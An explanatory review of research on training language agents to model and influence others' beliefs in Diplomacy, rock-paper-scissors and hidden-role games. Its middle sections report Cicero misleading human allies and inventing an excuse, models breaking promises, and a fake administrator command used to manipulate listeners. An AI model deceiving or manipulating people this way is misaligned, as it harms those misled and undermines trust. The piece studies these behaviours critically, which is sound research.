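# Training language agents to predict and communicate beliefs in social games, and what it shows about theory of mind

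## Hidden information, messages and the idea of theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence what they do. Psychologists have studied it in children and animals since the late 1970s. More recently, AI researchers have tried to train it into language models through games in which each player knows something the others do not and can change what others think by talking. Meta's Cicero, which negotiated with human players in the board game Diplomacy, is the best-known early example. Many of these models play well, but it is harder to tell whether this is because they keep track of what other players believe or because they have learned moves and phrases that happen to win.

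In this setting, a belief is the set of probabilities a player assigns to hidden facts or to another player's next move. Someone who thinks Ana is the traitor with probability 0.7 has a first-order belief. If that person also thinks Ben assigns this a probability of only 0.1, that is a second-order belief, a belief about what another player believes. Beliefs can be nested further ("I believe that you believe that I believe"), but game-playing systems tend to model only the first few levels. In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) built agents for a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own. The researchers modelled each player's belief about its own cards and its estimate of a partner's belief, and argued that these two levels are enough for efficient play.

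### The false-belief test

In the standard test of theory of mind, a child has to predict what someone with a false belief will do. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer "in the basket", the child has to distinguish Sally's belief from the facts, which most children can do from about the age of four.

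Language models now pass the test too, but this is weaker evidence of theory of mind than it may seem. Stories like Sally's are common in training text, and small changes to them have caused models to fail. On deliberately difficult variants, accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B, both models from 2024. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites these earlier results as a reason to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

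They did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts, took the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between words) from one prompt, pasted it into the other, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. Heads around layers 29 to 35 signalled whether Sally's belief was out of date, and heads in later layers retrieved the location. The same middle-layer heads also signalled whether information was out of date in prompts about a photograph of a scene that had since changed, and in prompts about Python code, where `b = a.copy()` preserves the old contents of a list and `b = a` does not. A signal extracted from the photograph prompts shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one extracted from the belief prompts.

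So the model does more than repeat memorized Sally stories. It also seems to handle this part of the task with a general mechanism that detects when a record no longer matches the world, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether belief-specific computation exists as well. This generality hardly matters for the definition at the top, because attributing a false belief mostly requires detecting that someone's picture of the world is out of date, whatever else the same heads do.

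The definition also requires a model to apply its knowledge of mental states, and models have been much weaker at this. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on short stories with two-option questions. The model correctly identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do next only 28.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so something biased the model towards the wrong answer, plausibly its own knowledge of the facts. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%, so it had often been failing to apply knowledge it already had.

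### Why games, and which ones

The rules of a game fix what is hidden, and the software records it, so researchers can score players' beliefs. If a player gives a 0.8 probability that Ben is a werewolf, a researcher can check that against Ben's actual role. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool that asks players for such beliefs after every public statement. It asks a copy of the player's context, so the answer never affects the game. The same approach can measure how messages change beliefs. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) compares observers' beliefs before and after each accusation.

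Games also have winners, but winning is a cruder measure than it seems, because a villager can vote out a werewolf for a bad reason. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition with 944 submitted agents, where the rankings for one hidden-role game partly reflected which agents survived other agents' invalid moves.

Three kinds of game recur in this research.

- **Diplomacy.** Seven players each command a European power on a map set in 1901 and try to control 18 of 34 supply centres. Before each round of moves they negotiate, often in private, and then write secret orders that take effect simultaneously. There are no dice, and no promise binds anyone.
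- **Rock-paper-scissors.** Two players choose at the same moment: rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, paper beats rock, and equal choices tie. The game has one equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone), in which both players pick each move at random one time in three.
- **Hidden-role games.** A secret minority plays against a majority that must find it by discussion. In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, the werewolves choose a victim each night and all survivors debate and vote someone out each day; the villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves by matching the villagers in number. Avalon replaces the killings with missions that traitors can secretly sabotage, and Among Us puts impostors among a spaceship's crew.

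Most of the talk in these games is cheap talk, which means that players give up nothing by sending a message and are not bound by what they say. A listener can decide whether to believe a message only from what they can work out about the speaker. A bet in poker is different because it puts chips at risk, and a hint in Hanabi is different because the rules require it to be true.

### How a language model learns a game

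The player in these experiments is a language model. It receives the rules, its role and the conversation so far as text, and writes its next move or message as text. A policy is the rule that turns what a player has seen into what it does next, so here the policy is the model. Training changes the model in two main ways.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples, such as transcripts of strong human players, by making the recorded next words more probable. This quickly produces fluent play, but it also copies the players' mistakes, and the training doesn't depend on whether a message worked.

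Reinforcement learning uses the model's own play. The model acts, a score called the reward comes back, and the update makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. One common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several completions of the same situation and compares them with each other. Completion $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose an accused werewolf tries four different defences from the same point in the game, and one leads to survival (reward 1) while three lead to exile (reward 0). The successful defence gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The update then raises the probability of the words in the successful one and lowers it for the rest. If all four had ended in exile, every advantage would be zero and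 the model would learn nothing from them.

This calculation does not account for why a defence worked, so if the listeners would have accepted any confident sentence, the model learns to write confident sentences.

The listeners are often copies of the same model, an arrangement called self-play. It gives endless practice against an opponent of equal strength. But copies can settle on a private code, or on bluffs that fool only each other. To limit the drift in language, many training runs subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model and maximise

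$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another (zero when they are equal). If the trained model writes a phrase with probability 0.5 and the starting model with probability 0.01, the penalty for each use is $\beta \log(0.5/0.01)$, or about $3.9\beta$. The phrase will persist only if it raises the reward by more than that. The penalty keeps messages close to natural language but doesn't ensure that they are true.

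The choice of reward probably matters more than the algorithm. An outcome reward depends only on who won or on the final score. An auxiliary reward depends on an intermediate skill, such as predicting a hidden role, and a belief-change reward depends on how far a speaker's message moves listeners' beliefs towards a target. Two older projects show the effects of these extra rewards, though they used small neural networks instead of language models.

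Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to hide a target location from an adversary in a simple two-dimensional world. The agents' reward was $r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda r_{\text{ToM}}$, where the second term is the negative of an agent's error in predicting the other agents' beliefs. The hiding team averaged 2.76 points per game with that term and 2.21 without it. The result is preliminary because it comes from one environment and five training runs. An agent can also increase this term by steering towards situations in which the others' beliefs are easy to predict. Oguntola and colleagues intended this, but it means that a higher prediction reward does not necessarily show that an agent is better at inferring others' beliefs.

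Fuchs and colleagues rewarded Hanabi agents for hints that moved a partner's estimated belief closer to the truth. They found that giving the agents nested beliefs as an extra input raised scores above the baseline only when combined with this reward. An agent can evidently have an estimate of its partner's belief without benefiting from it.

### Four explanations of good play

A trained model may win most of its games for several reasons. It may represent what the other players believe and choose its moves and messages accordingly (belief use). It may have learned rules that link visible behaviour to good replies, such as "vote for whoever hesitates", without representing anyone's beliefs (cue rules). It may have learned the habits of the one opponent it trained against. Or it may play an equilibrium strategy, which doesn't require a model of the other players. For example, a player who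 picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent.

All four can produce the same win rate. They make different predictions once something changes.

| | New opponent | New game | Only the other player's knowledge changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief use | Adapts after seeing some play | Prediction carries over once the agent has the rules | Moves and messages change |
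| Cue rules | Holds up while the cues mean the same thing | Fails where the cues mean something else | No change unless a visible cue changes too |
| Fitted to one opponent | Drops sharply | Drops sharply | No change |
| Equilibrium play | Same play as before, missing easy wins | Needs a new solution | Changes only if the training game included the difference |

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against opponents that repeated a single move. LLAMA-2 70B predicted the next move correctly 96.8% of the time. But with a win worth 1 point and a tie 0, it scored 0.97 points per round less than the best reply would have, which is roughly as bad as random play. A simple program that counted past moves fell short by 0.08. Riemer and colleagues call predicting an opponent's moves accurately literal theory of mind, and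 adapting one's own play to them functional theory of mind. The models are long out of date, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gap between the two abilities among the main criticisms of theory-of-mind testing.

The equilibrium explanation predicts near-even play across the three moves, but a model that could not use the history would also play this way, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Equilibrium play is guaranteed not to lose on average only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Diplomacy has seven players, so this guarantee does not apply and strong play there needs another explanation.

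Separating reasoning about beliefs from following cue rules requires a game in which a familiar cue misleads. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) does this by adding a Jester, a player who wins only by being voted out. In ordinary Werewolf, exiling whoever looks most suspicious works as well as reasoning about other players' goals, but with a Jester it can lose the villagers the game. Villagers run by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, won all 11 games without the Jester and 35% of games with one. Even a perfect reasoner would win less often with a Jester, since nobody can see who the Jester is, so the drop overstates the failure of reasoning. It does show that the perfect record in the ordinary game was little evidence that the model could reason about other players' goals.

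The cleanest way to test whether an ability transfers to a different game is to keep the logic and change the surface details. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o which of two containers a person would open, one nearby and one across the room, given the person's tastes and beliefs about the fruit inside. They then asked the same questions about two film screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. The model's predictions in the two settings correlated only moderately (r = 0.48). People may not mind a long wait and a short walk equally, so their answers might also differ between the settings, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The design is still the right one for testing a trained game player.

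The last column is the hardest to test, and the best model for a test comes from work on animals. In the goggles test, an animal first learns from its own experience that one of two similar-looking barriers is see-through and the other is opaque. It then meets a person behind one of them, whose behaviour does not reveal whether they can see through it, so the animal has to infer this from its own experience. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) found that dogs remembered which barrier was which but were no more likely to follow a person's gaze through the transparent one. A version for language agents would keep two listeners' words identical and tell the agent that one of them had received a private report. The report would have to be new to the game, because if it were part of training, an equilibrium policy would already contain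 the right message for each case.

Researchers still disagree about what would count as success. Riemer and colleagues hold that adapting well to others is the whole capability, whether or not the agent has an explicit model of their minds. Muchovej and colleagues require a causal model that runs from mental states to behaviour and stays consistent across settings. The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because rules based on cues can be narrow or broad. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes a candidate shortcut that amounts to answering with wherever the object was when the character left. This rule gives the right answer in the Sally-Anne test, but it fails if Anne telephones Sally to say that she has moved the marble. A longer list of rules could cover telephone calls and notes left on the table, and the more ways of finding things out the list covers, the less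 it differs from an account of what Sally believes.

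## Diplomacy: predicting intentions from conversation and speaking from a plan

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a convenient first case because its predictions about other players are explicit. A planning program assigns a probability to each move a rival might make, and a separate language model writes messages to fit the resulting plan. With most trained language models, researchers have to infer from answers or activations whether the model has any estimate of what a rival will do. Cicero negotiated with people in ordinary English, and nobody had to keep their word, whereas the agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* used a fixed protocol of binding contracts.

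### Predicting moves from the board and the conversation

Meta's team trained a model on 125,261 human games from webDiplomacy to predict a player's orders from the board, the recent moves and the messages that player had seen. About 40,000 of the games included the players' conversations, nearly 13 million messages in all. A model trained this way copies human mistakes and also learns accidental links between phrases and orders, which makes its predictions brittle.

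Learning purely from self-play had failed for a different reason. It produced a superhuman agent in a two-player version of Diplomacy without messages, but the same method did poorly in games with several human players because the agent had settled on conventions that its potential allies did not share.

Cicero combines human data and self-play through an algorithm called piKL. The algorithm assumes that each player $i$ wants a good result but also plays roughly as people do, and it looks for the policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

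$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected result when the others play $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is the prediction of the model trained on human games. The number $\lambda$ sets how closely the player sticks to human habits. At each step the algorithm reweights the human prediction by the value of each action,

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

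where $Q_i(a)$ is the value of action $a$ against everyone else's currently predicted play. It averages the result with its earlier estimates and repeats, since each player's best move depends on the others'.

For example, suppose England has promised to retreat, so the human prediction is 80% retreat and 20% attack, but attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. The predicted chance of an attack becomes 22% with $\lambda = 1$, 40% with $\lambda = 0.1$, and 97% with $\lambda = 0.02$. Cicero used a range of $\lambda$ values for each player, which covered both people who play conventionally and people who take whatever is most valuable. It handled lying the same way, without estimating during play whether a message was deceptive. A promise raised the predicted chance that a player would do what they said, and any gain from breaking the promise lowered it.

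The planner also had to track what each player knew, because players negotiate in private. For each rival, it ran a separate calculation involving only Cicero and that rival, using only their conversation. If Cicero and Germany had agreed to attack England, the prediction for England did not assume that England knew. The same calculation estimated what Cicero seemed likely to do based on its conversation with England, and England's predicted moves depended on that estimate. This comes close to a second-order belief about what England expects from Cicero. But the designers wrote the procedure by hand, so it is not evidence that such beliefs emerge from training.

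Cicero then chose the action with the best expected result given these predictions, with a slight preference for actions that fitted its own side of the conversation. It estimated those results with a network trained by self-play reinforcement learning, again with a penalty for straying from human play. The self-play games contained no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation. So Cicero learned from reinforcement learning which positions and moves were good, but was never rewarded for a message.

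In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and has just proposed a truce to England. When England accepts, Cicero assigns an 85% probability to the English fleet leaving the Channel and pulls back its own fleet and coastal armies. When England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero assigns about a 90% probability to an attack and sends its fleet against Edinburgh. When England accepts on the condition that France vacates Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because leaving would expose France too much. The board is identical in all three cases, so only England's messages account for the differences. The team chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often messages mattered this much.

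### Turning the plan into a message

The team trained Cicero's dialogue model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, to predict the next message in human Diplomacy games. With this training alone, the model would have produced plausible messages with no particular connection to what Cicero was about to do, so the team added an input called the intent, which lists orders for the sender and the recipient. Training the model to use this input required an intent label on every message in the training data, but the human players had not recorded their intents.

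The orders that players gave at the end of the turn would have been bad labels for their messages. If a player writes "I'll support you into Holland" and then attacks, labeling the message with the attack would teach the model to lie by promising support when it plans to attack. Even an honest player's orders may not match an earlier message, because later messages may change the player's plans.

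Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained another model to infer which orders a conversation implied. They first dropped the 5% of turns that looked most like lies, which they found by using a dialogue model to estimate how likely someone was to open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". To label a message, they cut the conversation off right after it, added lines in which both players confirmed their orders, and recorded which orders the model then predicted. On a small hand-labelled test set, the predicted orders matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

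The team used the "truthful" subset only to train this labelling model. The dialogue model's training data still included human lies, but their labels mostly matched the words, so a false promise of support carried the label "support". The dialogue model therefore learned to write messages that agreed with whatever plan it received. During play, it received the orders Cicero currently intended to give, so its messages tended to be true when sent. Given a false plan, it would presumably write false messages just as fluently.

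For the recipient's half of the intent, Cicero considered only orders that the recipient was reasonably likely to give and picked the ones that were best for Cicero. Orders for later turns came from a model of human play, not from the planner. In messages from 126 game situations, conditioning on intents raised the share that expert players judged to fit Cicero's plan from 83% to 93%.

Several filters then discarded bad candidate messages. An ensemble of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsense in a small test. Another filter dropped messages that made the intended orders seem less likely. On its test set, it had a recall of 65% and removed 24% of all messages. A value-based filter recomputed everyone's predicted moves after each candidate message and dropped messages that lowered Cicero's expected result, mainly to stop it from telling players that it planned to attack them. In 62% of comparisons,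 experts preferred a message that passed this filter to one that failed it. The belief-change rewards in later work on Among Us use the same idea of scoring a message by how it would change other players' behaviour, but Cicero used the score only to reject messages, never to train the model that wrote them.

### Did Cicero win by talking?

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Negotiation rounds lasted five minutes, and games stopped at the end of game year 1908. Unless someone won outright, the seven players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held, so the average share was one seventh, or 14.3%. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its 82 human opponents 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. The opponents did not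 know that a bot was in their game, and none sent a message during play suggesting that they had noticed.

This was a major result at the time, but the score does not separate skill in communication from skill in tactics. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. Before each round of talks, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as a truth or a lie. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

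The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient had not already planned the move but then ordered it, and a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move but did not order it. They used software to translate the messages into moves so that they could count both.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
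| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. Distrust of bots may explain some of this gap. The players knew that there were bots in the game and got good at spotting them, and they marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of other people's. Cicero's design may also have contributed, because Cicero proposed only moves that the recipient was already fairly likely to make, which left little room for changing anyone's mind.

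A second experiment avoided the problem of distrust because it had no human players. In 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about game actions, or random messages from old human games. What they wrote made almost no difference to how well the copies did. The best condition gained 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

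Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero knows what moves to make but "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". This is hard to reconcile with the truce example, but the 8.6% in the table supports May, since it means people changed Cicero's orders less than half as often as they changed each other's. The experiment with copies can't measure how much talk helps against people, who might well refuse to ally with a player that sends random messages. Still, the most likely explanation of Cicero's results is that it was very good at predicting and choosing moves, and that its messages were good enough not to hurt its play.

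### Did Cicero deceive its allies?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read transcripts of its games and called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still lists Cicero as an example of premeditated deception.

Park and colleagues' main case comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind after promising to defend England, because it had already made the plan with Germany. In another game Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked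 why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Meta's team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero sometimes departs from what it discussed with a player because its plans have since changed, but that it "does not intentionally lie". The team added that the best human players rarely lie either, because lying destroys the trust they have built.

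Both descriptions fit Cicero's design better than the dispute suggests. Cicero recomputed its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise that matched the plan when sent could be false a minute later. The attack on Russia could easily have happened this way. The intent also covered much less than people talk about. It was only a list of orders, so it could not represent a conditional promise such as "I'll defend you if someone invades". Statements about later turns did not come from the planner. The girlfriend message did not concern orders, and the dialogue model had learned from people, who make excuses like this. Finally, the dialogue model sometimes contradicted its intent, and the filter meant to catch this missed about a third of the cases in its test.

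The value-based filter is harder for Meta to explain away. It removed messages that would have hurt Cicero's position, so it would have blocked an honest warning to England but let a reassuring message through. No part of Cicero was designed to plant a false belief, but the filter favoured messages that left the victim unsuspecting. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as a system in which hiding information emerged without an explicit model of the opponent. Both parts of that description are wrong, because Cicero predicted every opponent's moves and its engineers added this filter deliberately.

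Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "deception". Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, which does not require a system to have beliefs or intentions. By that definition, the North Sea exchange looks like deception. Meta's denial is about intent, and Cicero's architecture supports that denial for the current turn's orders. "Largely honest" seems to fairly describe what Cicero says about those orders, but not its promises in general.

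A few transcripts can't show how often Cicero misled people. The flagged rates in the table are lower for Cicero than for humans, but only 51% of the detector's flags were correct in a sample the researchers checked. The detector also missed agreements to form an alliance, which are a large part of Park and colleagues' complaint. The human players' own labels are more informative about humans. Players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, about 5.3% of the total, and 45 of their messages to each other, about 2.0%. People therefore lied to the bot at more than twice the rate they lied to each other.

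### Judging an offer by who gains from it

Cicero had no lie detector during play, but its value network turned out to be useful for building one. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, looked at messages in which one player asks another for a move and promises a move in return. The recipient can accept or stick to the original plan (refuse), and the sender can keep the promise or break it. Write $R$ for the value of the recipient's position and $S$ for the value of the sender's, both as Cicero's network estimates them. The researchers computed three quantities:

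$$\text{bait} = R(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - R(\text{refuse}, \text{keep})$$

$$\text{switch} = R(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - R(\text{accept}, \text{break})$$

$$\text{edge} = S(\text{accept}, \text{break}) - S(\text{refuse}, \text{break})$$

Bait is what the recipient would gain by accepting if the sender kept its promise, and switch is how much worse off the recipient would be if the sender broke it instead. Edge is what the sender would gain if the recipient accepted and the sender broke the promise. As an invented example, suppose Italy asks France to move an army out of Burgundy and promises to attack Munich. France's position is worth 0.20 under its original plan with Italy attacking Munich, 0.26 if it accepts and Italy keeps its word, and 0.12 if it accepts and Italy does not. The bait is then 0.06 and the switch 0.14. If Italy's position also improves from 0.17 to 0.22 when France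 accepts and Italy breaks its word, the edge is 0.05. All three are positive, so the offer is tempting but dangerous for France, and Italy has a motive to deceive.

A small classifier received these three numbers along with the text of the message. It was tested on 1,000 messages from human games, including 80 that the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24. Llama 3.1-8B, prompted with the board, the message and Cicero's predicted orders for the sender, flagged 45.5% of all messages. It caught over half of the lies, but fewer than one in ten of its flags were correct. Llama 3.1-8B is a weak baseline by now, and a current model would probably do much better.

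Of the 61 lies that the classifier missed, 41 contained no proposal that the software could turn into moves, such as false excuses and declarations of loyalty. On a second, larger set of games, human reviewers agreed with 73% of the classifier's flags. So a player can spot some lies by working out who would benefit from them, knowing nothing about the liar except the liar's interests. Spotting the rest would require judging what the sender knows or how the sender usually talks.

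### General models without special training

Later models can play the full game, messages included, without any Diplomacy training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, and collects each model's messages and orders. In the standard test, the model under study plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, in 20 games that run to the game year 1925. The best results came from OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, two 2025 models that are no longer near the frontier.

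Better results did not always require better handling of other players. When researchers rewrote Devstral-Small's prompt to push it into attacking, with lines such as "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", it won 9 games out of 10 as France instead of 3. The new prompt covered how to use units and included examples of support orders, so it probably didn't improve the model's understanding of its rivals.

Duffy and colleagues also tracked promises, using one instance of GPT-4o to pick out the promises in a model's messages and another to check them against the orders that followed. On average, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35% of its promises, the lowest rate, and Kimi-K2 broke 51%, the highest. Cicero's 0.76% is not comparable because it is a share of all messages, not of promises. The four models broke 60–78% of their promises to attack together or to support another player's units, but only 10–49% of their promises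 to stay neutral or not to attack. Duffy and colleagues think this may be because models are starting to weigh how much a promise would restrict them, and break the most restrictive ones more often.

A more mundane explanation is that the models failed to write the orders they had promised. A valid support order has to name the other unit and its move exactly, while staying neutral usually requires doing nothing. Duffy and colleagues note in their 2025 preprint that general models rarely use support orders and often get them wrong. The reliability check can't rule out this explanation, because it compared GPT-4o with itself at different sampling settings. Before calling a broken promise a betrayal, we would want evidence that the model never meant to keep it, such as a contrary plan in its private diary.

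The same caution applies to claims that these models adapt to their opponents. Kimi-K2 wrote aggressive messages to weak opponents and more restrained ones to strong opponents, which Duffy and colleagues take as a sign of opponent modelling. But the model could equally have been reacting to the state of the board, since a player facing strong opponents is usually in a worse position and has less reason to be aggressive.

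Their persuasion experiment is the clearest example of a model influencing others without much insight into them. The researchers set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using one assigned method. Mistral-Small played the other powers. Lying won over a listener 11% of the time, and appeals to reason, empathy or fairness had little success. A fake administrator command, which ordered the listener to reply "Yes, my liege", worked 31% of the time. The researchers had supplied the command, so the model playing Turkey didn't need to estimate what any listener believed. If training rewarded that model for shifting listeners' attitudes, it would probably learn to use similar phrases quickly, but they would probably stop working against a listener that ignores fake commands.

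### Training models to negotiate

Researchers have also tried to make models negotiate more like people. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label human messages for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and sharing information. All eight correlated positively with gaining supply centres in the same year, with coefficients between 0.13 and 0.24. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains, because players who talk more use more of every tactic, and players in strong positions have more to talk about.

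Li and colleagues then had three open models write replies in 1,000 situations from human games. The models used a different mix of tactics from humans, especially a Llama model that its developers had trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought all three closer to the human mix. Players counted as successful if they gained supply centres in that phase, so the training set can include messages that did not contribute to the gain. Li and colleagues did not test whether the tuned models win more games.

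This is still imitation of human messages. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for strategic decisions in Diplomacy, and Richelieu, a 2024 system by Guan and colleagues, used self-play to improve a language-model agent for the game. But no arXiv paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to report reinforcement learning of a language model on full-press Diplomacy, the version with free negotiation. Such work may have appeared elsewhere or exist unpublished inside a company.

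Cost alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of a full game between 24-billion-parameter models at about $1. At that price, playing out eight continuations from each of 10,000 situations would cost at most around $80,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a large AI company. Noise in the reward seems to be the bigger obstacle. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game. If the reward were based on the game's outcome, all of them would get the same score, even if one saved an alliance and another was pointless. That score would also depend on the unpredictable decisions of six other players.

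## Rock-paper-scissors with conversation: rewarding accurate prediction or rewarding influence

Which message helped is much easier to tell in a game with a few lines of talk and one decision. In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) let two language models chat before a single round of rock-paper-scissors and trained one of them to win. Because the conversations were short, the researchers could replay them from the middle and compare the results of different replies. They tried two auxiliary rewards, one for predicting the rival's move and one for making the rival easier to beat. The second worked far better, which at first sight suggests that winning by talk doesn't require accurate beliefs about the listener.

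### Why talk can pay when the equilibrium is random play

Talking doesn't help either player when both play the equilibrium strategy, which is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Every move breaks even on average against that strategy, so no message can improve the speaker's result. The other player has no reason to listen either, because a speaker who expected to be believed would lie.

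Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, showed how lies can still benefit the liar. The paper analyses a two-move game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The sender first announces what it intends to do, and the announcement itself doesn't affect the payoffs. If everyone is fully rational, the announcement carries no information and the receiver ignores it. Crawford then added players who follow simple rules. Some receivers believe every announcement, and others assume that every one is a lie. A rational sender does best with the message that fools whichever kind is more common. When rational players are common enough on both sides, everyone's expected payoff is the same as it would be without talk.

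The same reasoning applies to rock-paper-scissors. If the speaker says "I'll play rock", a listener that believes it will play paper, so the speaker should play scissors. A listener that expects this trick will play rock, so the speaker should play paper. Either way, a speaker that knows one fact about how such listeners react can win repeatedly without working out what this particular listener thinks.

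### One learner and one fixed opponent

Both players in GameTalk are copies of a small Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, and only one of them learns. On each turn, a player writes reasoning that its rival never sees, then either sends a message or ends its side of the conversation by choosing a move. Each player has at most five turns. The learner always speaks second so that it can't open every conversation with the same line. If the rival chooses its move first, the learner finds out that the rival has moved but not what it played.

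To compare replies, the researchers stop a conversation at one of the learner's turns and copy it. The learner writes a new reply in each copy, the two models play every copy to the end, and each reply earns the reward from its own copy. The GRPO update uses only these new replies and the reasoning before each one. A reply's reward still depends partly on luck, because the later turns also differ between copies.

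The researchers also tried two other training methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and the self-taught reasoner method (STaR). DPO takes pairs of replies from the same branching point and makes the more successful reply more likely relative to the other. STaR generates many whole conversations, keeps those with the highest rewards, and fine-tunes the learner on all its turns in them.

A fixed opponent prevents the private codes that can develop in self-play. It also makes it easy for the learner to pick up the habits of one model.

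### Three signals and a bound on the payoff

At any point in a conversation, the researchers can ask the rival how likely it is to play each move, and ask the learner what it expects the rival to do. Call these two sets of probabilities $\pi_{\text{true}}$ and $\pi_{\text{belief}}$. The first signal, Internal State Evaluation, measures how accurate the learner's belief is:

$$\text{ISE} = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{true}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{belief}})$$

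It is zero for a perfect belief and negative otherwise. The second signal, State-Relative Performance, measures how well the learner's choice of move fits its own belief, right or wrong:

$$\text{SRP} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{belief}}[u] - U_{\min}}{U_{\max} - U_{\min}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{belief}}[u]$ is the payoff the learner would get on average if its belief were correct, and $U_{\max}$ and $U_{\min}$ are the best and worst payoffs that any strategy could get against that belief. An SRP of 1 means that the learner plays the best reply to its belief, and 0 means that it plays the worst. The third signal, Leverage Opportunity, is the payoff of the best reply to what the rival is actually going to do:

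$$\text{LO} = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; b \sim \pi_{\text{true}}}[u(a,b)]$$

LO rises when the rival becomes easier to beat, whether or not the learner notices.

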